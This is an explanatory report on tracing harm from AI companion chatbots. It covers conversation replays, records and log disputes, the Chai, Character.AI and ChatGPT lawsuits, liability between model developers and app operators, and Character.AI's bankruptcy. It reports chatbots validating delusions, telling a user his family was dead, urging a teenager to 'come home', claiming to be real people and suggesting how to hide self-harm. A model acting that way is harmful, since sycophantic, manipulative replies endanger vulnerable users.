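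### Choosing the alternative

The percentage of harmful replies prevented always depends on what replaces the suspected part. The example compares the user's notes with an empty memory, but few companion apps would sell without memory. Suppose a memory system that recorded both sides of each conversation would have produced harmful replies 15% of the time. Replacing the notes with that system would have prevented half of the harmful replies, while removing memory entirely would have prevented 80%. The operator would prefer the comparison with the better memory system, and the family would prefer the comparison with no memory.

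The investigator also needs alternative models to compare with the one the app used. Comparing it with the version from just before an update isolates the effect of that update. A competitor's model from the same month shows what the operator could have used instead. The same network before post-training is not a realistic alternative for a companion app. The investigator should report comparisons with more than one alternative and explain why each was a realistic option at the time.

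Sometimes the original model is unavailable. Anyone who saved an open model's weights can still run it, though only the operator may have the version it adapted. For a closed model, outsiders depend on the developer for access. A replay through a public API isn't reliable even if the model's name is unchanged, since Kirgis and colleagues saw one such model's behaviour reverse within two months.

Testing a successor model would probably understate the harm. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' audit, newer models generally behaved less concerningly than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Companies also differed widely. On a scale where 1 means no concerning behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 and the next best model, GPT-5, averaged 3.02. A substitute model could therefore give a weak result where the original would have given a strong one. If the developer still has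 the retired model's weights, the practical solution is for it to run the test under an independent expert's supervision.

### The records an investigator needs

Every step of a replay depends on records, and few of them are visible to the user.

| Record | What it is for | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Full chats, with dates and times | Finding the critical turn and rebuilding what came before it | App operator; the user may have a copy |
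| Model version and settings | Running the same model in the same way | Model developer for the weights; app operator for which model it called and when |
| System prompt and persona versions | Restoring the instructions | App operator; the creator may have a copy of the persona |
| Memory contents and the notes retrieved at each turn | Restoring or removing what the model was told about the user | App operator or the company that supplies its memory system |
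| Experiment assignments | Finding out which version of the product this user had | Whichever company ran the experiment |
| Notification logs | Matching the user's return visits to the app's prompts | App operator |
| Safety flags and reviewers' decisions | Finding out what a company noticed and did | Either or both |
| Internal metrics and launch reviews | Finding out what a company was aiming for and which risks it knew about | Whichever company made the decision |

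Investigators can easily overlook experiment assignments, the records of which users were given which version of a prompt. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises companies to test a new prompt on 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours before expanding it. An operator that follows this advice may run two people's companions on different prompts on the same evening, so its official prompt for that date may not be the one our user's Leo received. If the operator assigned people at random, an investigator can also compare the two groups' replies to test the prompt's effect.

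The records are easiest to collect when one company owns both layers. If Leo ran on an app like Tolan, the records would be split between Portola and OpenAI. Portola could run the whole replay while OpenAI still sold access to GPT-5.1. After that, Portola would need OpenAI's help, and OpenAI could rebuild the turn only if it had Portola's records or had kept the text that Portola sent. Records can also change owners, as in the sale of Character.AI's chats and models.

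Companies may delete the most useful records without meaning to hide anything. When a company expects a lawsuit, its lawyers normally tell staff to preserve relevant documents. The law firm Duane Morris warns in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that traditional versions of these instructions miss short-lived and system-generated data. The text an app assembles for each turn is data of this kind, and unless someone saves it, the investigator will have Leo's words but not the instructions and notes that led to them. The firm recommends building systems that can pause deletion for a particular user, region or product line.

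### Disputes over chat logs

Access to chats has already become an issue in several lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT. The same issue would arise with a dedicated companion app.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid delusions about her. The estate says in the lawsuit that OpenAI declined to give it the full chat history (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'*). The publicly known chats come from hours of videos in which Soelberg scrolled through his conversations. The videos show the chatbot affirming his belief that his mother was monitoring him, but no specific discussion of killing her or himself. Soelberg chose what to film, so an investigator with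 only the videos could replay some disturbing turns but could not tell whether they were typical or whether the critical turn was missing.

The estate also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing of GPT-4o into a week. An investigator would need the launch reviews, rather than a replay, to test that claim. OpenAI did not address the merits of the allegations in its first statement.

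A company with the full log can use it in its own defence. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT coached him. OpenAI answered that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death and that it directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The count is relevant, but a chatbot could recommend a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous replies between those messages. An investigator would need to know how many messages warranted a referral, what the other replies contained, and whether referrals became rarer as the conversations went on.

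Courts can quickly order a company to hand over chat logs. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. On 13 April, within days of the filing, a California judge told OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The complaint also shows why safety flags matter. It alleges that an automated system deactivated the man's account in August 2025 under the label "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that a human reviewer restored it the next day. If that is right, he could continue because of a decision by a person at the company, not because of the model or the app's automated checks.

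In the lawsuits over the February 2026 shootings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to keep the 18-year-old shooter's ChatGPT logs sealed. They cited provincial privacy law, the police investigation and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge rejected these arguments, partly because OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT. She ordered the release of the logs on 8 December with narrow redactions, but held back the conversations about weapons and explosives, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

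Publishing the conversations would let outside researchers check either side's reading of them, but the researchers couldn't replay them without the model and the hidden instructions. A full history also has to include every account a person used. In this case, OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025, but she opened another and continued. An investigator would want to know whether any memories carried over to the new account.

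An investigator can reconstruct a turn from one person's log, but needs other users' logs to find out how common a behaviour was. The most extensive dispute over such logs arose in copyright lawsuits that newspapers and authors brought against OpenAI. The National Law Review reports that the company had retained "tens of billions" of chat logs in the ordinary course of business. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that in December 2025 a federal magistrate judge again refused to let OpenAI withhold 20 million of them on privacy grounds, because the logs were de-identified and a protective order limited their use.

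In March 2026 the same judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, all from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she also ordered it to hand over parts of its president's journal. Families suing over a companion app could ask for both kinds of records. Logs from before and after a safety filter was added would help show what it changed, and executives' notes might show why the company waited to add it.

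Researchers without a court order can still learn something from public data. Williams and colleagues repeated their replay with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to release. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's recent private data. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and consists of general ChatGPT use, so it would probably be less accurate for predicting how a companion behaves after a year with the same person.

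Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the copyright plaintiffs asked the court in July 2026 to penalise OpenAI. They allege that the company deleted ChatGPT logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their work. In a case about a companion app, a tool for searching outputs could find other users who received replies like Leo's, and a tool for searching training data could help find where the model learned to write them.

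## Cases where the model developer and the app operator are different companies

When one company trains a model and another runs the app, each has a reason to blame the other for a harmful conversation. But in 2023, after a Belgian man who had used the app Chai died, one of its founders told reporters not to blame the model's original developer.

### Chai and the model it adapted

The Belgian newspaper La Libre, which called the man Pierre, used chat logs from his widow. According to Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023), Pierre had become deeply pessimistic about global warming and isolated from his family and friends. For six weeks he confided in a Chai character called Eliza. It told him his wife and children were dead and wrote, "I feel that you love me more than her." He began asking whether Eliza would save the planet if he killed himself. His widow said that without the chatbot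 he would still be alive.

Chai adapted its model from GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI had released for anyone to download. Chai co-founder Thomas Rianlan told Vice that it would not be accurate to blame EleutherAI's model, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work.

Rianlan had little to gain from saying this, so it is good evidence of who did the tuning, but it is weaker evidence of what caused the replies. EleutherAI had not trained GPT-J to be safe in conversation, and the original model might have written something just as dangerous in the same role. To find out, an investigator would have to give Pierre's messages and Eliza's persona to both GPT-J and Chai's version, with and without any reward model that chose among the replies. They would also need to know which Eliza he talked to, because besides the app's default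 Eliza, there were several that users had created with different personalities.

The app also lacked basic safeguards. Belgian journalists tested Chai for a report now in the AI Incident Database. One of its characters encouraged suicide, and the app showed no warning or helpline. The app filtered sexually explicit messages, but users could turn that filter off. After Pierre's death, Chai began showing a helpline message in dangerous conversations, but Vice found that the chatbot would still discuss suicide methods when asked.

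Chai could change the persona, the filter, the choice among replies and the weights of its own version of the model. EleutherAI could not see the conversations or take back a model others had already downloaded. Rianlan's view of who was responsible therefore matches what each organisation could control, although nobody has published a test of what caused the replies.

### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

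The companies' roles are less clear in the best-known American case. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Character Technologies both trained the model and ran the app at the time, so Google was at most a supplier to the company.

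In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' requests to dismiss the case. A judge deciding such a request must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the order's account of events is Garcia's.

Sewell started using the app in April 2023. He talked to characters presented as a teacher and a licensed therapist, but mostly to Daenerys and Rhaenyra Targaryen, from the *Game of Thrones* franchise. The Daenerys character asked him to stay faithful and not to entertain romantic interest from other women. Some of his conversations turned sexual. Within a couple of months he had become withdrawn. He quit his school basketball team and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without Daenerys. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed him with anxiety and a disruptive mood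 disorder, and blamed social media.

His parents took away his phone on 23 February 2024. Five days later he found it and promised Daenerys that he would come home to her. When he asked what would happen if he came home right away, the character urged him to do so, and he killed himself moments later.

None of those last messages mentioned suicide, so a filter that searched for the word would have missed them. Recognising the danger would have required linking "home" to an earlier exchange, in which Sewell had called the world cruel and told Daenerys he would keep trying to get back to her so they could be together. The app layer determines how much of that history the model or a safety filter receives, while the model's training affects whether it detects the connection.

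Garcia's complaint lists faults in both layers.

| Alleged fault | Where it would arise |
|---|---|
| No check of users' ages | App layer |
| No way to report a problem | App layer |
| No setting to exclude indecent content | App layer |
| Dots that make the character seem to be typing | App layer |
| Characters presented as therapists, which the app often recommended | App layer, including whoever wrote the characters |
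| Stuttering and sounds such as "Uhm" | Model training, instructions or both |
| Characters insisting that they are real people | Model training, instructions or both |
| Sexual conversations with a minor | Model, persona and missing filters |
| Use of Sewell's data to hold his attention and train models | Both layers |

In testimony to a Senate committee, Garcia (2025) also objected to memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

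The complaint alleges that characters written by users depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. This is plausible for a character with only a name and a greeting, but less so for one with a long definition. The user's contribution would therefore have to be tested for each character. The question mattered less in *Garcia* because Character Technologies controlled both the model and the app.

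### Google's alleged contribution

Garcia alleged that Google contributed through the model's origins, computing infrastructure, and staff. Shazeer and De Freitas had developed LaMDA, a conversational model, as engineers at Google. They wanted to release it in 2021. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, but encouraged them to keep working on the technology. They began planning their start-up while still at Google and left in November 2021. The complaint suggests that the model behind Character.AI also began at Google.

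In May 2023 Google's cloud business agreed to supply the specialised chips that ran Character.AI's model. Google received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 it struck a $2.7 billion deal for a non-exclusive licence to the model and rehired both founders and several key employees. McKim (2026), in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*, calls the deal a unique route to "acquiring" the company.

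That deal came five months after Sewell's death, and it let Google use Character.AI's technology, not the reverse. It may help show how close the companies were, but it cannot have contributed to what the chatbot wrote in February 2024.

The claim about the model's origins is more important, but also vaguer. The complaint's phrase "invented and initially built at Google" could mean that the founders took trained weights, code or only their knowledge of how to build such a model. If they took weights, LaMDA's behavior would have carried over directly into the new product. If they brought only knowledge, Character Technologies would have had to train its own model, and any sycophancy in it would more likely reflect that company's choices.

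### Two ways to hold a supplier liable

A company that makes a part is not automatically liable for harm done by the finished product. The component part doctrine, as the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set it out, gives a claimant two routes:

- The part was defective, and it caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

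Suppose a truck's brakes fail. If a brake disc left the factory with a crack, its maker may be liable by the first route. If the disc was sound but too weak for a heavy truck, and the maker's engineers helped choose and fit it, the maker may be liable by the second route. A maker that only sold the same sound disc from a catalogue would probably not be liable by either route.

Judge Anne Conway first considered technology that Google had made public. She wrote that Google had not supplied a part if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA's. She cited a case in which generic drug makers had used the same labels as other companies, and the court refused to treat those other companies as suppliers of a part. But Garcia had alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the design of Character.AI.

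Conway relied on the cloud agreement for Google's participation in the integration. Garcia alleged that without Google's chips Character.AI "wouldn't be a product", and Conway thought this considerable involvement supported the claim. The alleged defect was the model's humanlike nature, which led Sewell to read too much meaning into its words. This reasoning follows the second route. Conway did not separately analyse whether a model supplied by Google would have been defective on its own.

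Her reasoning about the chips is the weakest part of the ruling. An app may need a supplier's chips to run, just as it needs electricity, without the supplier having any say in the app's design. Conway herself cited a case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, and the court found that this was not substantial participation in integrating them. Renting out chips seems to involve even less design work. Evidence that Google staff had helped fit a Google model into Character.AI would be a much better basis for the claim.

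Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia alleged that Google's researchers had reported on the dangers of LaMDA. Conway held that this allegation, if true, could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective.

Conway considered whether Google had helped Character Technologies by comparing Google's cloud services with Twitter's services in an earlier Supreme Court case about the terrorist group ISIS. Anyone could use Twitter on the same terms, whereas Google, according to the complaint, had adapted its services to Character Technologies' specific needs. This distinction is relevant to companies that sell access to models, since many offer a standard service and also give large customers extra engineering help.

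### Design, ideas and speech

In Florida, strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, applies only to products. The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Conway held that it was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, as opposed to the ideas or expressions within it. Her examples of design were the missing age checks and reporting tools, the humanlike mannerisms, and the lack of a way to exclude indecent content.

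This division between design and ideas does not match the division between the app layer and the model layer. Mannerisms reach the user only as words that a model has generated, yet Conway treated the decision to program them as a design choice. A court could likewise treat training a model to maximise return visits as a design decision, even though its effects appear only in conversation. A defendant would answer that a reply such as "Of course she's jealous" is an idea, and that product law does not cover ideas. A claimant therefore probably has a stronger case against the decision that made such replies likely than against any particular reply, but needs the training records to make that case.

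The defendants also invoked the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Character Technologies argued that the amendment barred the lawsuit, just as it had barred similar claims against other media for decades. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she said the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She was not prepared to hold that they were at that stage of the case. The free speech organisation FIRE, which reports the company's argument on its page about *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the judge's analysis cursory.

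If higher courts decide that a chatbot's output is protected speech, claims about what it wrote will become harder to win, while claims about age checks or reporting tools may survive. This could shift liability toward app operators, who would face more of the lawsuits, including some over deaths in which the model's training mattered more than the app's design.

### A settlement before any findings

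Conway dismissed only Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In a statement to Law360 for *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Google said that it strongly disagreed with the ruling, that it and Character.AI were "entirely separate", and that it had not created, designed or managed the app or any part of it. Garcia's lawyer Matt Bergman called it historic that Google could be liable as the maker of a component.

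Neither statement had been tested against evidence. Conway had decided only that Garcia's allegations, if true, were enough to let the claims continue. Summaries of the case can easily omit that condition. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025) first describes what Garcia alleged, but then states that Google "substantially participated in integrating its models into Character A.I.", as though the court had found this.

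In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle Garcia's case and others over injuries to underage users, including the suicides of two teenagers, according to court documents described in Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (Levine, 2026) reports that the terms are confidential and that the companies did not admit liability. No court therefore decided whether Google had supplied any part of the model, whether the app was defective, whether a defect caused Sewell's death, or how the companies should have divided the damages. *Litigation Case Study*, by the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, calls the May 2025 ruling a significant precedent. Lawyers can cite it, but a decision by one trial judge does not bind other courts.

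Other families' cases continued, and several states opened investigations. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc*, Kentucky's Attorney General sued the company and its two founders, but not Google. According to Mondaq's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against CharacterAI*, the state alleges that the company later reused people's data to fine-tune its model and concealed how it collected and used children's data. The state also objects to the lack of age gates, parental consent and identity checks.

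Kentucky's approach avoids some of the difficulties in Garcia's. A state that accuses a company of deceiving consumers may not have to prove whether the app or the model caused a particular child's death. The claim about fine-tuning also covers both, since the app collected the data that the company allegedly used to train the model.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

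The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays 404 Media's reporting on a declaration by Adams, says the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026. That is about $7 million a month, and its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August it was losing $8–9 million a month. Garcia's complaint had already alleged that the founders' return to Google left behind "a shell of a company". The bankruptcy is consistent with that allegation, but the cost of running the product could also explain it.

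Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed Character.AI's planned sale of user data (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). They argued that the company had promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). The data covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. According to California's attorney general, it included chat histories, IP addresses and risk scores the company had given to flagged users (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Character.AI Chat Sale*). *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports a $10 million bid, with no privacy limits on the buyer, from a company formed only a day earlier.

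On 2 December, Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for its app, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company holds.

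The company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said chats would move with the platform so that existing users could keep their accounts and characters, and that Smirks and Pangs would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Both deals need the bankruptcy court's approval, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December 2026.

### What an insolvent operator means for claimants

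A bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company, although governments can continue many enforcement actions. A family with an unpaid claim then has to share the remaining money with other creditors. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) announces a sale "free and clear" of claims to the fullest extent the law allows. If the court approves those terms, a family generally cannot collect from the new owner for harm that happened under the old one.

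The two winning bids come to about $52 million, but not all of that is cash. The company had more than $50 million in debt when it filed, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are generally paid before ordinary creditors. Suppose a court values a family's claim at $10 million and ordinary creditors receive 30 cents on the dollar. The family would get $3 million from the operator and have a strong reason to seek the other $7 million from a solvent supplier.

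Whether the supplier would have to pay all of that depends on the state's rules for dividing responsibility. If it has to pay more than its share, it can often seek reimbursement from the operator, but a claim against a bankrupt operator may be worth very little. A model supplier can therefore end up paying more because its customer has run out of money.

The sale would also give Smirks and Pangs the AI models and the adult users' chats, which an investigator needs to replay a conversation. The company has not explained in its announcement what will happen to the minors' accounts. Deleting them would protect the children's privacy but could destroy the best evidence in their families' lawsuits. The court could protect both interests by having an independent custodian keep a sealed copy, accessible only to the people concerned and their experts. The custodian would also need the risk scores,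 because they could show which users the company had identified as in danger.

Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, argues that the court should pause the sale of the data and models until it knows how the company built the models, because they may derive from data the company had no right to collect. This inquiry could also help injured users by revealing where the models came from, which nobody established in Garcia's case. But if it led to an order to destroy the models, investigators would need sealed copies of those as well. Some of the people who could explain the company's training decisions have already left. Bot Mutiny reports that many employees quit because they doubted the company would survive.

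### Suppliers that did no integration work

When an app's operator is insolvent, it matters more whether a claimant can recover damages from the model's supplier. Most suppliers have a looser connection to an app than Garcia alleged Google had to Character.AI. According to Adams's declaration, by 2026 Character.AI was cutting costs by post-training open models instead of building its own. The developers of those models may never have had any contact with the company.

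No court has yet applied the component part doctrine, after hearing evidence, to a developer whose model runs in another company's app. The likely results below are extrapolations from the reasoning in *Garcia*.

| What the developer did | Could the part be defective? | Did the developer help to integrate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Published its methods | It supplied no part | No |
| Released weights, with no further contact | Possibly, if the fault was in the weights as released | No |
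| Sold standard access through an API | Possibly | Probably not |
| Sold access and helped to tune the model or write instructions for the companion | Possibly | Probably |

Released weights are harder to classify than published methods. Conway's remark about public technology concerned a company that used something similar to LaMDA. An app that runs downloaded weights contains the developer's actual work, so the weights look much more like a part. But strict liability traditionally applies to businesses that sell products, and EleutherAI gave GPT-J away. A commentary in the Restatement of Torts, the legal reference work from which Florida's courts took the doctrine, also treats basic raw materials such as sand and gravel as incapable of defective design, because the fault lies in how the manufacturer uses them. GPT-J, which could continue any kind of text, was fairly close to a raw material.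 A model that its developer has already trained to be warm and agreeable is further from one, because some of the behaviour at issue is there before the operator does anything.

A developer that offers a model through an API is clearly selling something, but it usually sells the same thing to every customer. Portola uses GPT-5.1 for its Tolan companion, and OpenAI also sells that model to companies with very different products. Providing all customers with general documentation on writing system prompts would probably not count as substantial participation. The case for participation would be much stronger if the developer's engineers helped a companion company make its characters more engaging, and the engineers' emails and test results would be the evidence to look for.

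The first route requires no participation, but the claimant has to show that the model itself was defective. In the invented replay of Leo's conversation, the sycophantic model alone raised the rate of harmful replies by only four percentage points. A family could argue that this increase shows a defect, but most of the harm appeared only when the app also supplied the user's notes.

Harm from such a combination fits the second route best, because a part that causes little trouble alone can make the finished product dangerous. But that route covers only suppliers that helped with the integration. A developer that sold standard access might therefore not be liable for most of the harmful replies, even though restoring its earlier model would have prevented 83% of them. This rule is defensible when the operator is solvent and could have tested the combination before launch, but it works badly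 when the operator is bankrupt or when the developer knew about a fault in the model that its customers had no good way to find.

A claimant could also sue the developer for negligence, which does not depend on the component part doctrine. In *Garcia*, Conway let the negligence claim continue because the complaint sufficiently alleged a duty of care. On the facts alleged, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing Character.AI and were in a position to control that risk. A developer that runs its model through an API receives every message and can change the model or cut off a customer, while one that has released its weights can do neither. Under this test, the developer selling API access would be easier to hold responsible, even if both models had identical weights and were used in the same kind of companion app.

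## Cases against companies that own both layers

When one company trains the model and runs the app, a family knows whom to sue. OpenAI trained GPT-4o and ran ChatGPT, so it can't blame a supplier for the model or a customer for the app. But the family still has to identify a defect, propose a safer design and ask a court for a particular remedy, and all three depend on whether the harm came from the model's training or the app's design.

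A single company may consist of several legal entities. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2025) represents Jacob Irwin, who alleges that ChatGPT caused him to develop delusions. According to his complaint, one OpenAI subsidiary developed the product commercially and managed his subscription, while another owns the GPT-4o model. Irwin sued both, so the division between product and model should not leave him without a defendant.

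### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI from four California counties (*Order Re*, 2026). Coordination puts one judge in charge of evidence-gathering and shared legal questions, but the lawsuits remain separate and need not go to trial together. The proceeding is called ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431).

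OpenAI supported coordination. Adam Raine's parents, who had filed the oldest case, and First County Bank, which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, opposed it. Murphy found the cases complex and suitable for coordination but did not consider whether ChatGPT was defective. He also paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over, which made OpenAI's request for a pause unnecessary.

At a hearing in July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge, Ethan Schulman, that the roughly two dozen lawsuits could soon become 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In August he appointed four co-lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December there were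 33 coordinated lawsuits, and whether ChatGPT is legally a product or a service was still in dispute, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

The lawyers who sought coordination argued that their eight original cases involved the same product, the same model version (GPT-4o) and harms that arose in or after April 2025. They said five features fostered dependence: persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, a push to prolong conversations, and constant availability. Evidence about how OpenAI trained GPT-4o could help all eight plaintiffs, but evidence about memory is more specific to each plaintiff because ChatGPT stored different things about each person.

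Allan Brooks's case suggests how a plaintiff might try to connect a harm to one version of the model. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that he used ChatGPT for emails and other work without trouble for nearly two years, until the product changed without warning. Zane Shamblin's parents likewise allege that ChatGPT caused their son's mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). A change in the same person's experience is useful evidence because their personality and history stay largely the same. But OpenAI's April 2025 update changed the use of both memory and user feedback, and people may also start asking different questions, so the date alone can't show whether the product design or the model training caused the harm.

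Newer lawsuits may involve models other than GPT-4o. Charbel Habib alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor to his 15-year-old son Mathias, introduced dark existential ideas without prompting, and romanticised death. Mathias died in April 2026, months after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. If he was using a later model, evidence about GPT-4o's training would be of limited use to his father. The allegation also differs in that ChatGPT is accused of leading its user rather than agreeing with him.

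### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in California on 11 April 2025. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), Matthew and Maria Raine accuse OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence, and of unfair business practices. Their main allegations concern both product design and model training.

| Subject | Allegation | Where the fault would lie | What the public can examine |
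|---|---|---|---|
| Training | GPT-4o was sycophantic, and OpenAI weakened its guidance on suicide | Model layer | OpenAI's behaviour guidelines, but no training records |
| Memory | ChatGPT stored intimate details in a way that fostered dependence | App layer, and the model's use of the details | Quoted conversations, but no full record of what the system stored and retrieved |
| Humanlike style | ChatGPT imitated human empathy | Model training, instructions or both | Quoted conversations |
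| Failure to end conversations | OpenAI could detect danger but let the conversations continue | App layer and the model's guidance | Message counts from the lawsuit |
| Release | OpenAI launched GPT-4o without adequate safety testing | Both layers | Allegations about the schedule, but no complete launch review |

The entries on memory and style rely on the coordination petition, in which lawyers for other families described allegations common to all eight cases.

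OpenAI's guidelines are the strongest evidence so far, because the company wrote them. TIME quotes guidelines from July 2022 in which OpenAI instructed the chatbot to refuse conversations about self-harm: "Provide a refusal such as 'I can't answer that.'" In May 2024, shortly before GPT-4o's release, OpenAI wrote that "the assistant should not change or quit the conversation", but also instructed it not to encourage self-harm. The family alleges that OpenAI relaxed the guidelines again in February 2025, according to Futurism.

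These documents show that OpenAI changed what it wanted the model to do, but not why, or how much the change affected the replies Adam received. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that OpenAI made an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". Another possible reason is that refusing to talk to a suicidal person could leave them alone at a dangerous moment. Internal messages about the change might show which reason mattered, and replaying Adam's conversations under the old and new guidance could measure the effect on the replies.

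TIME reports that the family must prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. That proof matters to an accusation of deliberate wrongdoing, but a strict liability claim over the design does not require it, so the family could win that claim even if they fail to prove what OpenAI knew.

The evidence of sycophancy is more indirect. The seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to Fortune (2025). The allegation does not include how many people gave such warnings or what testing they were based on. OpenAI has admitted that its late-April 2025 update was too flattering, but the update came about two weeks after Adam's death and so cannot have contributed to it.

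OpenAI said in August 2025 that GPT-5 had made significant progress over GPT-4o in reducing sycophancy and avoiding emotional reliance (Fortune, 2025). This comes closer to an admission about the model Adam used, though OpenAI did not concede that GPT-4o was defective or harmed him. California generally bars plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, but its Supreme Court held in 1974 that this bar does not apply to strict product liability. If ChatGPT counts as a product, the family may therefore find it easier to use GPT-5 as evidence of a defect in GPT-4o.

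### What the message counts can prove

According to the Raines' lawsuit, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages as self-harm content. Fortune also reports that after Adam attempted suicide in March, ChatGPT suggested clothing to hide the marks.

The 1,275 mentions of suicide are weaker evidence than they sound, because a reply that urges someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. The 377 flags are more informative because they suggest that OpenAI's software detected many of the dangerous messages. If so, the failure lay partly in what the product did next. OpenAI could have used those flags to trigger an automatic cut-off without changing the model's weights.

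The flags also help assess OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT told Adam to seek help more than 100 times. If it gave about 100 referrals, each after a different flagged message, around 277 flagged messages (73%) received none. This estimate is rough because some flags may have been false alarms or on ChatGPT's own replies, and one referral could reasonably cover several messages in a row.

According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the family also alleges that Sam Altman moved up GPT-4o's launch to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible". A rushed launch could explain how OpenAI missed faults in either layer, but it isn't a fault in the product. The family would need to show that OpenAI skipped a specific test that would probably have detected the behaviour that harmed Adam.

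### OpenAI's answer

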